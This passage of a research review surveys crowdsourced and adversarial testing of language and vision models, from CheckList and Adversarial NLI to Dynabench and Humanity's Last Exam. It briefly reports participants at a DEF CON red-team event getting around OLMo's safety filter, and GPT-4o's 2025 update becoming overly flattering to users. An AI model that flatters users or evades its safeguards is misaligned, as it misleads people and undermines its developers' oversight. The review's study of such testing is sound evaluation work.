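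This supports the view that the training data had too few pictures of the kinds participants named. It also gives some support to the prediction in IBM's patent application that training on what a crowd finds will improve a model, although these were new pictures rather than the original errors. But the score covers the whole test set, so it doesn't show that the classifier made fewer mistakes on clear glasses. The experiment also combined clear glasses with covered faces and had no separate group for dark lenses, although five participants had suspected them.

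Cabrera and colleagues also collected 55 reports on a model that captions pictures. The word "frisbee" stood out on the map because the model described many standing dogs as holding a frisbee.

### Structured testing without a crowd

Developers can also look for unknown failures by working through a list of things a model should be able to do. Ribeiro and colleagues ran a controlled study of this approach with CheckList, their tool for writing tests from sentence templates. They asked 18 people with experience with language models to test a version of BERT that decides whether two Quora questions mean the same thing.

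The participants had two hours, including instructions, and worked in three groups of six. One group had no help. Another had a list of abilities to test, such as handling negation, names and the order of events. The last group had the list and CheckList's templates. Participants rated the severity of each failure, and the last column counts those they thought were at least worth investigating and fixing:

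| Average per person | Tests written | Cases per test | Bugs found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 5.8 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| List of abilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 198 | 6.2 |

Most of the gain came with the list. The further rise from 5.5 to 6.2 bugs is small for groups of six people. People with the list also wrote more tests, which explains part of the difference, but about 54% of their tests found a bug, compared with 38% for people without help.

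The templates helped more with checking whether a failure recurs. With about 200 cases per test, a developer can see how often the model fails instead of relying on a handful of examples. Ribeiro and colleagues note that people in the other two groups often tested the right ability but missed the bug because their test cases were too similar.

Participants rated the bugs they had found themselves, but someone who had written none of the tests gave almost the same ratings overall. Only one of the 18 participants had worked on this task before, so this study, like Deblinder's, doesn't show what the model's own developers would have learned.

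Ribeiro and colleagues also worked with the Microsoft team behind a commercial sentiment service, who knew their model well. The team already used public benchmarks and its own test sets for things like negation and emojis, and had fixed many bugs that customers or colleagues had found. In a session of about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests and ran about 20, with help from CheckList's creators. Some tests covered hashtags such as "#IHateYou" and indirect complaints such as "I wish it was good".

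The team found many bugs it had not known about and planned to fix them in the next version. This nearly meets the standard for a discovery, because the developers were testing their own model on new cases and their usual tests had missed the bugs. But Ribeiro and colleagues don't say how many bugs there were or whether the team fixed them. They also didn't compare the session with five more hours of the team's ordinary testing.

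A crowd is worth paying for only if it does better than a session like this. A later section covers newer tools, such as AdaTest and AdaVision, that use AI models to suggest tests.

### What have product teams done with reports from outside?

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of a developer handling a crowd's reports. At the August 2024 DEF CON hacking conference, 495 people tested OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and submitted 200 reports in two days. A panel from the institute and its partners decided whether each report showed that the model fell short of its documentation.

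The panel sent most reports back at the first review, most often because they gave one example of a known kind of failure instead of showing a systematic flaw. It later paid $50 for some interesting single prompts and $500 for systematic flaws. It gave out $7,400 in total, including a $1,000 bonus, so at these rates it accepted at most 12 systematic flaws.

One participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, and the panel changed the documentation to rule out this use. But other documentation that the participants had not seen already ruled it out. The institute therefore knew about the risk, and the participant had found a gap in one document. The organisers had also made the documentation's claims unrealistically ambitious to give people something to disprove.

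While processing the reports, the panel learned that the safety filter was more permissive than expected. When the filter flagged something, the system prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of simply refusing. Participants also got around the safeguards in ways the safety team had not accounted for. McGregor and colleagues expect later versions to benefit, but the only changes they report are to the documentation.

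The event addressed part of D2's objection. The software logged every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't hide the attempts where the model behaved well.

In other studies, the practitioners who read the reports were not responsible for the model. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 45 students look for harmful biases in the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the students wrote 164 reports. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with the pictures for "Indian people", which were much better quality.

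A separate crowd then read the reports, and on average about 80% of readers could understand why the writer found the output harmful. This shows that most reports were clear, but it doesn't show that the behaviour recurs. Ten industry practitioners thought the reports would help them take action. However, the students had not tested the practitioners' own products, so the study couldn't show whether a team would fix the problems reported to it.

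In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked four practitioners in online retail what they would need before acting on reports about a shopping assistant. The practitioners wanted to know what the testers had covered and whether a successful attack could be replayed after a fix. One wondered whether the failures came from the model or from a missing moderation layer, which would need a different repair. This study doesn't report any fixes either.

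Reports often lack the details that developers need. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. To fix a problem, developers need to know the model, its exact version, how the person was using it and where they were. Most of the reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box, so a developer may not be able to reproduce a real failure.

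Bug reports for open-source models are easier to count. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) looked at 5,302 reports on the code-sharing site GitHub and identified 705 verified failures, about 13%. The researchers first searched for words such as "error" and "crash", then removed duplicates and anything outside the study's scope, so the other 87% were not necessarily false. They also verified the failures themselves, so the figure doesn't show how many the models' developers confirmed or fixed.

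The clearest example of users' complaints leading to a fix happened outside any planned test. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it had become far too flattering. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* reports that the company's tests before release had generally looked good, as had its A/B tests, in which some users try the new version while others keep the old one. The company withdrew the update and, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, planned to let more users test models before release.

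The usual tests had missed this kind of flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, and enough users ran into it to show that it recurred. But the developers had some warning. OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers had found the model slightly "off". The company released the update anyway, partly because users in the A/B tests liked it. Taking the testers' doubts more seriously might have helped here as much as finding more errors.

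### A study that would settle the question

A better study would recruit teams that test their own models. Before the study starts, each team would write down up to 20 weaknesses it already suspects, with examples, and hand over its usual test results. The limit and the examples matter because a vague entry such as "unusual language" could cover almost anything the team found later.

The researchers would then assign the teams at random to three groups:

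| Group | What the team works with |
| --- | --- |
| Existing errors | errors from its fixed test set |
| Crowd errors | errors that a crowd has written for its model |
| Structured testing | a list of abilities and templates, as in CheckList |

The two groups that read errors would use the same interface, so a better tool couldn't explain a difference between them. All three groups would have the same number of hours and the same budget. If the crowd costs $2,000, the existing-errors group could spend that amount on labelling more random inputs, and the structured-testing group could spend it on more staff time.

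Each team would describe each failure it found precisely enough for a stranger to test it, for example "the model gives the wrong label when the words after 'but' reverse the sentiment". For each description, people who don't know which group the team was in would write 200 new inputs that fit it and 200 similar ones that don't. Others would decide the correct answers without seeing the model's. If the model fails on 30% of the first set and 10% of the second, the difference is 20 percentage points, give or take about 8, so the failure mode is real.

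The people who judge the answers should not know which group the answers came from. In a study by Park and colleagues, 71 students tested a shopping assistant with and without help from AI agents. The share of attempts in which the students thought they had found a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2% with the help. But one of the agents also told the students whether it thought the assistant had failed, and they usually agreed with it, so part of the increase may have come from students becoming quicker to call something a failure. Park and colleagues suggest having experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help.

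The main result would be how many confirmed failure modes each team had that were neither on its list nor visible in its usual tests. The researchers would need a strict threshold for confirming a failure mode. If every wrong guess had a 5% chance of passing by luck, a team that made 20 wrong guesses would get credit for about one.

The hardest part would be finding enough teams. If the number of discoveries per team has a standard deviation of 1.5, the study would need about 35 teams in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of one discovery. Fewer teams would be enough if each tried more than one method on different models, in a random order.

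Six months later, the researchers would ask which failures the teams had tried to fix, and would then test the new versions. These tests would need fresh inputs, because a team could have trained its model on the old ones without solving the wider problem. The researchers would also rerun the original fixed test set to check for regressions.

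## What happens when testing is repeated as models improve?

When developers retrain a model on the errors a crowd has found and have the crowd test it again, the new model is usually harder to fool, and each new error takes more effort to find. The retrained model also does better on inputs like the ones the crowd wrote, but there is much less evidence that it does better on other inputs. Most of the experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and used models that are now very old, so their comparisons between methods are more useful today than their scores.

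### The cycle in Adversarial NLI

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) ran this cycle three times. The task was natural language inference, here judging how a sentence relates to a whole passage. One passage explains that people use melee weapons in hand-to-hand combat, while ranged weapons act at a distance. A worker asked to contradict the passage wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat". The model answered that this follows from the passage.

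Each round works as follows:

1. A worker on Mechanical Turk receives a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and writes a sentence to fit. The target model answers at once and shows its probability for each label. If it gets the label right, the worker can try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.
2. Two other people label each sentence that seems to have fooled the model. If they disagree, a third person decides. One of the people who checked the melee sentence chose "neither", but the other two agreed with the writer.
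3. The researchers set aside some of the validated errors as that round's test set. Most of the other sentences become training data, including those the model got right.
4. The researchers train a new model on these sentences and on all the earlier data. The crowd then starts again with the new model and new passages.

From the second round on, the researchers trained several versions of the model and picked one at random for each turn, so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single version.

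| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target model | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Sentences collected | about 19,000 | about 47,000 | about 103,000 |
| Apparent errors | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Validated errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average number of tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Average time per validated error | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |

The validated error rate fell by more than half after the first round, partly because the researchers retrained the model on the crowd's sentences. They also replaced BERT with RoBERTa, a stronger model, and added training data from a fact-checking task. Rounds 2 and 3 make a fairer comparison because both used RoBERTa. The overall rate rose slightly in round 3, when the researchers added passages from news, fiction, debates and other sources, but on Wikipedia passages alone it fell from 8.1% to 6.9%. The average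 number of tries is also a little misleading, because workers limited to five tries can't average more than five.

The checkers confirmed about 62% of the apparent errors in round 1 but only about 49% in the later rounds. This makes sense because a better model makes fewer real mistakes, while workers still write sentences that don't fit their label. So validation matters more as models improve.

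The kinds of error changed too. Nie and colleagues classified 500 errors from each round. The share involving numbers, dates or ages fell from 38% in round 1 to 32% in round 2 and 10% in round 3 (though the paper gives 17% for round 3 elsewhere), while errors that depended on the meanings of words became more common. Workers may have moved on to harder kinds of inference because the model had improved on the easier ones, but the new passages in round 3 may also have contained fewer dates.

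### Dynabench and the validated model error rate

Dynabench made this procedure available for other tasks. Meta AI hoped it would create a "virtuous cycle", in which errors found in one generation of models help to train the next, which people then test in turn. To measure how often people succeed in fooling the models, Kiela and colleagues use the validated model error rate:

vMER = errors confirmed by other people / all examples collected

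Suppose workers write 1,000 sentences, the model seems to get 400 of them wrong, and validators confirm 330 of these errors. The vMER is then 33%. Unlike the robustness ratio in Challenge.AI, it counts the examples that the model got right.

These were the figures when Kiela and colleagues described the platform in 2021:

| Task | vMER | Examples | Rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech | 43.90% | 41,255 | 4 |
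| Sentiment | 35.00% | 19,975 | 3 |
| Question answering | 33.74% | 36,406 | 2 |
| Natural language inference | 33.24% | 170,294 | 4 |

These results don't show that models were worst at hate speech, because the tasks used different models, different writers and different web pages for writing examples. For hate speech, the organisers hired analysts and gave them training and feedback, while the other tasks relied largely on crowd workers. The definition of an error also varied. In question answering, the model had to pick out a stretch of text, and its answer counted as wrong if it shared too few words with the writer's.

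The 33.24% error rate for inference is puzzling. Dynabench's total includes the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, which had about 169,000 examples and an overall validated error rate of 9.52%. That leaves only about 1,000 examples for the fourth round. Even if all of them were errors, the combined rate would be about 10%. The 33.24% may cover only the fourth round, but Kiela and colleagues don't explain it.

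The measure is more useful for tracking one task over several rounds. If the writers, pay, instructions and source texts stay the same, a falling rate suggests the model is getting harder to fool.

### What each example costs

Kiela and colleagues asked the people who built three inference datasets what they had paid. Writing and validating an example cost about $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI, two ordinary datasets, and closer to $1.00 for Adversarial NLI. Fewer than one in ten sentences in Adversarial NLI was a validated error, so if the $1.00 is an average over all its sentences, each validated error cost about $10.50.

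Each error is likely to cost more to collect in later rounds, since workers need more attempts to fool a better model. Kiela and colleagues suggest that the extra cost could still be worthwhile if the resulting tests stay difficult for longer. It could also be worthwhile if the errors are especially good training data, and this second possibility is easier to test.

### Does training on the errors repair the model?

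Adversarial NLI gave an encouraging first answer. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa with and without the crowd's sentences and tested both versions on the validated errors they had set aside:

| RoBERTa's accuracy | Round 1 errors | Round 2 errors | Round 3 errors | SNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the crowd's sentences | 54.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% | 92.7% |
| With the crowd's sentences | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 92.6% |

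Random guessing would score about 33% on the crowdsourced errors. The model improved a lot on these errors without getting noticeably worse on SNLI, the ordinary test set.

However, the researchers also trained a version of RoBERTa that never saw the passages. It had to label the second sentence on its own, which it should only have been able to do by luck or by picking up on the writers' habits. It still scored 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3, only about two points lower on each than the version that read the passages. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the tests. It also suggests that much of what RoBERTa learned for the later rounds was the kind of accidental cue that adversarial data collection is supposed to remove.

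After four rounds of writing and retraining, the final model in Dynabench's hate speech project scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests for hate speech classifiers. Kiela and colleagues report a substantial improvement over the rounds, but they don't compare the final model with one trained on the same amount of new data from analysts who weren't trying to fool a model.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) made that comparison with a randomised experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned 741 workers to three groups, which wrote questions about the opening 100 words of Wikipedia articles and highlighted the answers. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote ordinary questions without a model. All three saw the same pool of passages and earned the same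 base pay, with a bonus of 15 cents for each question that fooled a model. The study covered a single round, took seven months and cost about $50,000, including pilots.

The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary questions. Training on the adversarial questions usually improved results on other adversarial tests. For example, RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer to 21.9% of an earlier set of adversarial questions after training on questions that had fooled BERT, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary ones.

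On nine of 12 outside datasets, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions than after training on adversarial questions, meaning ones that had fooled it. On a set of biomedical questions, it gave the exact answer 35.1% of the time after ordinary training and 23.5% after adversarial training. Adversarial training often worked better on DROP, a dataset whose creators had also collected it adversarially.

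One reason may be that workers avoided whatever the model was good at. In samples of equal size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when" and 220 with "who", compared with only 50 and 159 of the questions that had fooled BERT. Avoiding such questions is sensible when looking for errors, but a model trained only on the results sees too few ordinary questions about dates and people.

Kaushik and colleagues also trained models on a random sample of what the adversarial groups had written, whether or not the questions had fooled a model. Training on these samples usually worked better than training on the successful questions alone. They conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. Workers' mistakes are another possible explanation, since only about 20% of the questions were checked. If a worker highlights the wrong answer and the model gives the right one, the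 question looks like a success, so keeping only the successes also collects these mistakes.

Adding the original 23,100 training questions to both kinds of data narrowed the gap but often didn't close it. On the biomedical questions, BERT scored 31.7% when the mix included the successful adversarial questions and 38.8% when it included the ordinary ones. Nie and colleagues may have avoided this kind of damage because they mixed their 163,000 adversarial sentences with more than 900,000 ordinary ones. Diluting the errors this way seems a reasonable precaution against the harm Attenberg and colleagues warned of. The Deblinder experiment, in which targeted photographs improved a classifier for glasses, also kept some of the original training pictures.

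### Twenty rounds

It takes more than one round of testing to see what happens as the model being tested changes. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds by making the task very small. They used only ten passages, on subjects such as sound, yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday, and asked only whether a sentence definitely follows from the passage. With so few passages, a model could improve quickly.

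They compared three ways of collecting sentences:

- no model, where workers simply wrote sentences
- a fixed model, where workers tried to fool the same RoBERTa model in every round
- an updated model, where the researchers retrained RoBERTa after each round on everything workers had written for it so far

Workers wrote 550 sentences per round for each method, for a total of 11,000 per method, and nobody took part in more than one method. The researchers kept a sentence if the first three people to label it agreed, or if four out of five agreed when the first three did not. This left 7,684 sentences from the group with no model, 7,102 from the fixed-model group and 6,911 from the updated-model group.

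For the final test, the researchers and five other experts wrote 1,000 sentences about the same passages without using a model. They dropped 21 that people found ambiguous. They meant the test to be difficult without targeting any particular model's weaknesses.

Ordinary sentences gave the best results for the first four rounds. After that, their benefit levelled off, while the adversarial sentences kept helping. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the updated-model sentences scored 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary sentences, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. The model trained on the fixed-model sentences scored between the two, and people scored 93.2%.

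Each adversarial sentence cost about twice as much, so a fair comparison would be between 10 rounds with the updated model and 20 rounds without a model. Wallace and colleagues conclude from their accuracy curves that the adversarial sentences were still better value.

The experiment also gives cleaner evidence than Adversarial NLI that retraining makes a model harder to fool. Workers' success rate fell over the rounds against the updated model but stayed roughly constant against the fixed one, so workers getting tired or running out of things to write about the ten passages can't explain the fall.

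Workers wrote longer and more complicated sentences as the updated model improved. In round 20, one worker without a model wrote that Faraday's mother was named Margaret. A worker facing the updated model wrote "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", which requires counting relatives, and the model got it wrong. Workers facing the updated model also used more varied vocabulary and wrote sentences that resembled each other less, rather than finding one trick and repeating it.

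The benefit was smaller for ALBERT, another language model of the time. It scored 83.1% when trained on ordinary sentences and 85.8% when trained on updated-model sentences, which is about 16% fewer errors, compared with 26% fewer for RoBERTa. Some of the advantage therefore seems to come from sentences that fit the weaknesses of the model workers were trying to fool.

None of the three sets helped much with new passages. On two outside tests, all the retrained models scored about the same as the original model. Twenty rounds taught the models more about ten passages, but the results don't show that they became better at inference in general. Wallace and colleagues hope the result would carry over if someone ran the procedure on many more passages, which would be far more expensive.

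### Why progress can stall after three rounds

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) mathematically studied an idealised version of the cycle of testing and improving models. They proved that three rounds can greatly reduce errors, but that further progress is not guaranteed.

In their version, developers can always train a model that is wrong on at most a small share ε of its training data. A perfect crowd then finds all the inputs the model gets wrong. The developers mix these errors with the starting data, giving each set equal weight, and train the next model. After three rounds, they let the three models vote on every answer.

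The vote can be wrong only where at least two models are wrong. Suppose the starting data are a fair sample of all inputs, so that model 1 is wrong on at most ε of them. Its errors make up half of the data for model 2, so model 2 can get at most 2ε of those errors wrong. The two models therefore share mistakes on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of all inputs. The same reasoning gives 3ε² for models 1 and 3, and 6ε² for models 2 and 3, so:

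error of the vote ≤ 2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε²

If ε is 1%, the error falls from 1% to at most 0.11%.

Further rounds don't improve this guarantee much, because each old set of errors becomes a smaller part of the mixture. Suppose the mixture has 20 equal parts and ε is 5%. A model could get everything in one part wrong and still meet its target, so it may repeat errors that an earlier round corrected. Shirali and colleagues prove that however many rounds the developers run, there are cases in which the vote is still wrong on at least ε²/8 of inputs. These are worst cases, and other sequences of models could keep improving.

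The theory assumes that the crowd finds every error and that a perfect classifier exists. Real crowds miss some errors, and there may be no perfect classifier because people disagree about some of the answers. If the share of inputs with essentially random labels is larger than ε, those inputs come to fill a large part of the mixture, because models keep getting them "wrong". This could happen in a sentiment project that didn't remove ambiguous sentences.

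The theory is more pessimistic than practice because it assumes that ε stays fixed. Developers often have a better model by the next round, as Nie and colleagues did when they replaced BERT with RoBERTa, and a better model may have a lower ε. The result applies best to a team that keeps retraining the same kind of model.

To see whether stalling happens outside the worst case, Shirali and colleagues simulated the cycle on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. No people took part. Instead, after each round, a program gave more weight to the existing examples that the latest model got wrong. Over 100 runs on the pictures and 50 on the sentences, the average error levelled off above zero, even though they had kept only examples that a single model could label correctly.

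This is consistent with the gains that Wallace and colleagues saw after the third round. The theory assumes unlimited data, whereas their models started with no examples for the ten passages and received several hundred in every round. Some of the later gains may have come from having more examples. Their models' accuracy had also begun to level off by round 20, which is why they stopped there.

In theory, a more elaborate design can reduce the error further, to the order of ε³. The developers run the three-round cycle three times, each time adding the examples that the previous cycle's vote got wrong, and then take a vote among the three results. This requires nine rounds of data collection, and Shirali and colleagues think that going any further may be impractical.

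### Adversarial NLI and Dynabench today

Adversarial NLI is now a fixed test set. Kiela and colleagues note that in 2020, GPT-3 did barely better than guessing on it when given only a few examples to learn from. The leading models of late 2026 would almost certainly do far better, but no scores for them appear to have been published.

*VAULT* (2025) retrained a small version of RoBERTa on examples written by a language model and reports about 80% on Adversarial NLI. This result is hard to interpret because in 2019 a larger RoBERTa trained on all three rounds of the crowd's sentences averaged only 53.7%. The two tests may have differed.

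Dynabench still exists, but Facebook has passed it to MLCommons, an association better known for its tests of computer hardware. *Dynatask* (2022) describes a tool that lets anyone set up a task with a short configuration file. An undated MLCommons page, *Data-centric ML*, lists plans to add three tasks a year, including a major one such as safety, and to find a sustainable way to fund the research.

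Recent projects have used the Dynabench software for purposes other than collecting examples that fool a model. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, which used Dynabench to receive entries and display the rankings. For *CommonLID* (2026), Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues adapted it for labelling web pages in 109 languages and finished collecting labels in November 2025. Volunteers highlighted the parts of a page written in a language they knew, and those who labelled at least 100 pages could become co-authors.

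The organisers of WMDQS, a workshop on the quality of multilingual data, planned a related competition in rounds, each with newly labelled text and more languages. The competition kept the repeated rounds and human contributors, but the contributors labelled existing text instead of writing difficult examples. It is hard to find published projects from 2025 or 2026 in which people try to fool each newly retrained model.

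The idea of updating tests as models fail has lasted better than the original division of labour. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a survey of tests for robots and simulated agents, expects future benchmarks to add new failures, surroundings and hazards over time. It recommends saving old versions so that researchers can still compare results. In the arrangement it considers most plausible for the near future, people decide what to test, models propose the tasks, programs check that the tasks are solvable, and people approve or reject each update.

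## What can provoked errors say about how good a model is?

Provoked errors can show that a model has a weakness and often what triggers it, but on their own they can't show how often the model fails or whether it is better than another model. Samuel Bowman, a language researcher at New York University, has argued this most forcefully, although he objects to only one use of provoked errors.

### Bowman's argument

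In a talk, *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman considers datasets that consist entirely of examples that one specific system fails on. He thinks such data are promising for training models and analysing their behaviour, and perhaps for comparing the robustness of a known set of models. But he calls the method "unfixably broken" as a way to make benchmarks.

Bowman reasons that if a model makes any errors at all, somebody can collect them into a test on which it scores zero. A model that fails on one input in a million can get the same zero as one that fails on every second input. Models similar to the one whose errors were collected will also score badly, whatever their ability. Bowman calls such effects ranking artefacts, meaning predictable patterns in a ranking that don't come from differences in ability.

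Someone could also build a test from only the questions a person gets wrong. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, points out that the official answer in many language tests is whatever most annotators chose, and that even a careful reader will sometimes disagree with the majority. A test made up of only those cases would give that reader 0%, but the score wouldn't show that the reader can't read.

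Bowman also worries that quoting such scores without explaining where the test came from can lead people to present AI systems as less capable than they are, which he calls underclaiming. For example, he found a paper that cited Adversarial NLI as evidence that language models ignore negation. That test contains only sentences that particular models got wrong, so low scores on it can't support such a general claim.

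Researchers may hope that stressing a system's failures will discourage firms from using it harmfully. Bowman thinks this can backfire, because a firm that sees the system working well for its own purposes may stop listening to those researchers, even when they are right about other problems, such as bias. Understating what AI systems can do also makes it harder to prepare for ones that work very well. This second concern looks well founded, given how much language models have improved since 2021.

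### Two models with the same error rate

Suppose models A and B each get 10% of ordinary inputs wrong, and a crowd has collected a random sample of A's errors. A scores 0% on this set. B's score depends on how much its errors overlap with A's. If the two models' errors are independent, B still gets 10% of the set wrong and scores 90%. If B shares half of A's errors, it scores 50%.

Two more models show how misleading the ranking can be:

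| Model | Errors on ordinary inputs | Share of A's errors it also makes | Score on A's errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| B, independent of A | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| B, sharing half | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| C, independent of A | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| D, a partly repaired A | 5% | 50% | 50% |

Model C makes four times as many errors as model D on ordinary inputs, but scores 30 points higher on the test built from provoked errors. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, warn that such tests reward researchers for building models that are different rather than better. A researcher could even deliberately avoid the target model's training data so that the new model makes different mistakes.

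The scores can put a lower limit on a model's ordinary error rate. If A is wrong on 10% of ordinary inputs, and D gets half of those inputs wrong too, D must be wrong on at least 5% of ordinary inputs. Calculating this limit requires A's ordinary error rate, which has to come from a random sample. The set gives no upper limit, because D could also make any number of errors that A doesn't.

### Does this happen with real models?

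In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues, including Bowman, looked for the effect in 18 language models. Paying people to write a separate test against each model would have been expensive, so most of the experiments used AFLite, a program that picks hard examples from an existing test set. AFLite trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the examples, removes the test examples that enough of these classifiers get right, and repeats.

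The researchers filtered four test sets with each of the 18 models in turn, then ran all the models on what was left. Filtering with a stronger model generally made a test harder for all the models. On MultiNLI, an inference test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Guessing would score about 33%.

The ranking of the models also changed with the model used as the filter. When Phang and colleagues filtered a test with the same model they were testing, that model usually fell several places. The weakest models couldn't fall any further, and no model rose when it was used as its own filter.

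Some of the reshuffling may be noise. After filtering with strong models, scores on the inference tests were mostly between 35% and 45%, so a few examples could change a model's rank. On 1,000 examples, a score of 40% has a margin of error of about three points. Noise doesn't explain why each model consistently did worse on sets filtered with that same model. In the version published in 2022, Phang and colleagues add a program that alters existing examples, and report that rankings can depend on the choice of model with this method too.

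The evidence from human-written tests is weaker. RoBERTa, the target model in rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI, scored well below chance on those rounds, while most other models scored around chance. This fits Bowman's prediction, but writers had tried to fool only two of the models compared, and stronger models still tended to do better.

People can also create this kind of distortion on purpose. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) reworded questions from MMLU, the set of academic questions, without changing their meaning. Some changes affected one model but had little effect on others, and these could alter the rankings. Rankings can shift even in ordinary tests. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) drew sets of 1,000 questions and found that changing the mix of subjects could reverse the order of two models. In adversarial collection,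 the target model's weaknesses determine that mix.

### Several models in the loop

Kiela and colleagues acknowledge that a test may depend too heavily on the model it was written to fool. They suggest having writers try to fool several models with different designs, which can make comparisons between those models fairer. Suppose half the items in a test fooled model A, the other half fooled model B, and each model also fails half of the items that fooled the other. Both models score 25%, but model C, which nobody tried to fool, could still score 80%.

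Kiela and colleagues admit that they can't account for models that don't exist yet. They argue that a varied group of good models should be a reasonable approximation, which will be true only if later models fail on roughly the same kinds of examples.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, applied this idea on a large scale. Contributors tried their questions on several leading models before submitting them. All of the models had to get a short-answer question wrong, and all but one had to get a multiple-choice question wrong. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions for human review.

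GPT-4o, one of the models in the filter, scored 2.7% on the finished exam. Phan and colleagues say that such low scores are "partially by design". Some models outside the filter also scored low, such as Grok 2 at 3.0%.

The models used to filter the questions didn't score exactly zero because a model can answer the same question differently each time. A question that a model gets right half the time has a 50% chance of passing the filter, and the model may then get it right in the test. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress. The models tested were from 2024 and early 2025, and Phan and colleagues already thought that models might score above 50% by the end of 2025.

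Filtering can also give some models an unfair advantage. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, keeps only harmful questions that models from at least two of five families refused to answer. Those families might look safer than others as a result. Their models did score higher on average than models not used in the filter, which the study attributed to the strong results of the Claude and GPT models rather than to the filter. This kind of comparison can't fully separate the two explanations, since the families used in the filter may actually be safer. Running the same models on the rejected questions would help separate them.

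### Validators' mistakes matter more as models improve

Suppose people make 1,000 attempts to fool a model and really succeed 100 times. Validators check every attempt and are wrong 5% of the time. They confirm 95 of the 100 real errors, but they also mistake 45 of the 900 correct answers for errors. The developers then improve the model, and the next 1,000 attempts produce only ten real errors:

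| | First model | Improved model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real errors | 100 | 10 |
| Real errors confirmed | 95 | 9.5 |
| False errors confirmed | 45 | 49.5 |
| False share of confirmed errors | 32% | 84% |
| Apparent error rate | 14.0% | 5.9% |

The validators are as careful as before, but most of the errors they now confirm are not real errors. The true error rate has fallen by 90%, but the apparent rate by only 58%.

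If developers know how often validators are wrong, they can correct for it:

true rate = (apparent rate − v) / (1 − 2v)

Here v is the validators' error rate. For the improved model this gives (0.059 − 0.05) / 0.9, or 1%. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in v. If the developers thought v was 4% instead of 5%, they would get about 2%, twice the true figure.

Sending validators only the attempts that writers claim as successes helps. If the writers claim all ten real errors but only a tenth of the model's correct answers, the share of confirmed errors that are false falls from 84% to about 34%. Having more validators check each attempt also helps. If five people each independently err 5% of the time, their majority is wrong only about 0.1% of the time.

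Humanity's Last Exam shows how filtering can concentrate bad answer keys. When the official answer is wrong, a model that gives the right one is marked wrong, which helps the question pass the filter. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer, these would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 questions that passed, or about 16%. Human reviewers could then remove them, but Phan and colleagues didn't expect reviewers to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

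Many bad questions got through. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for research, found about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers wrong or misleading. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 physics questions and found that 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible official answer.

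*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the whole exam, accepting 668 questions unchanged, correcting 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. The faults included unclear wording and bad notation as well as wrong answers, so these counts don't mean most answers were wrong. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer had been faulty. Part of the gain may come from the repair process, in which experts could consult answers from models.

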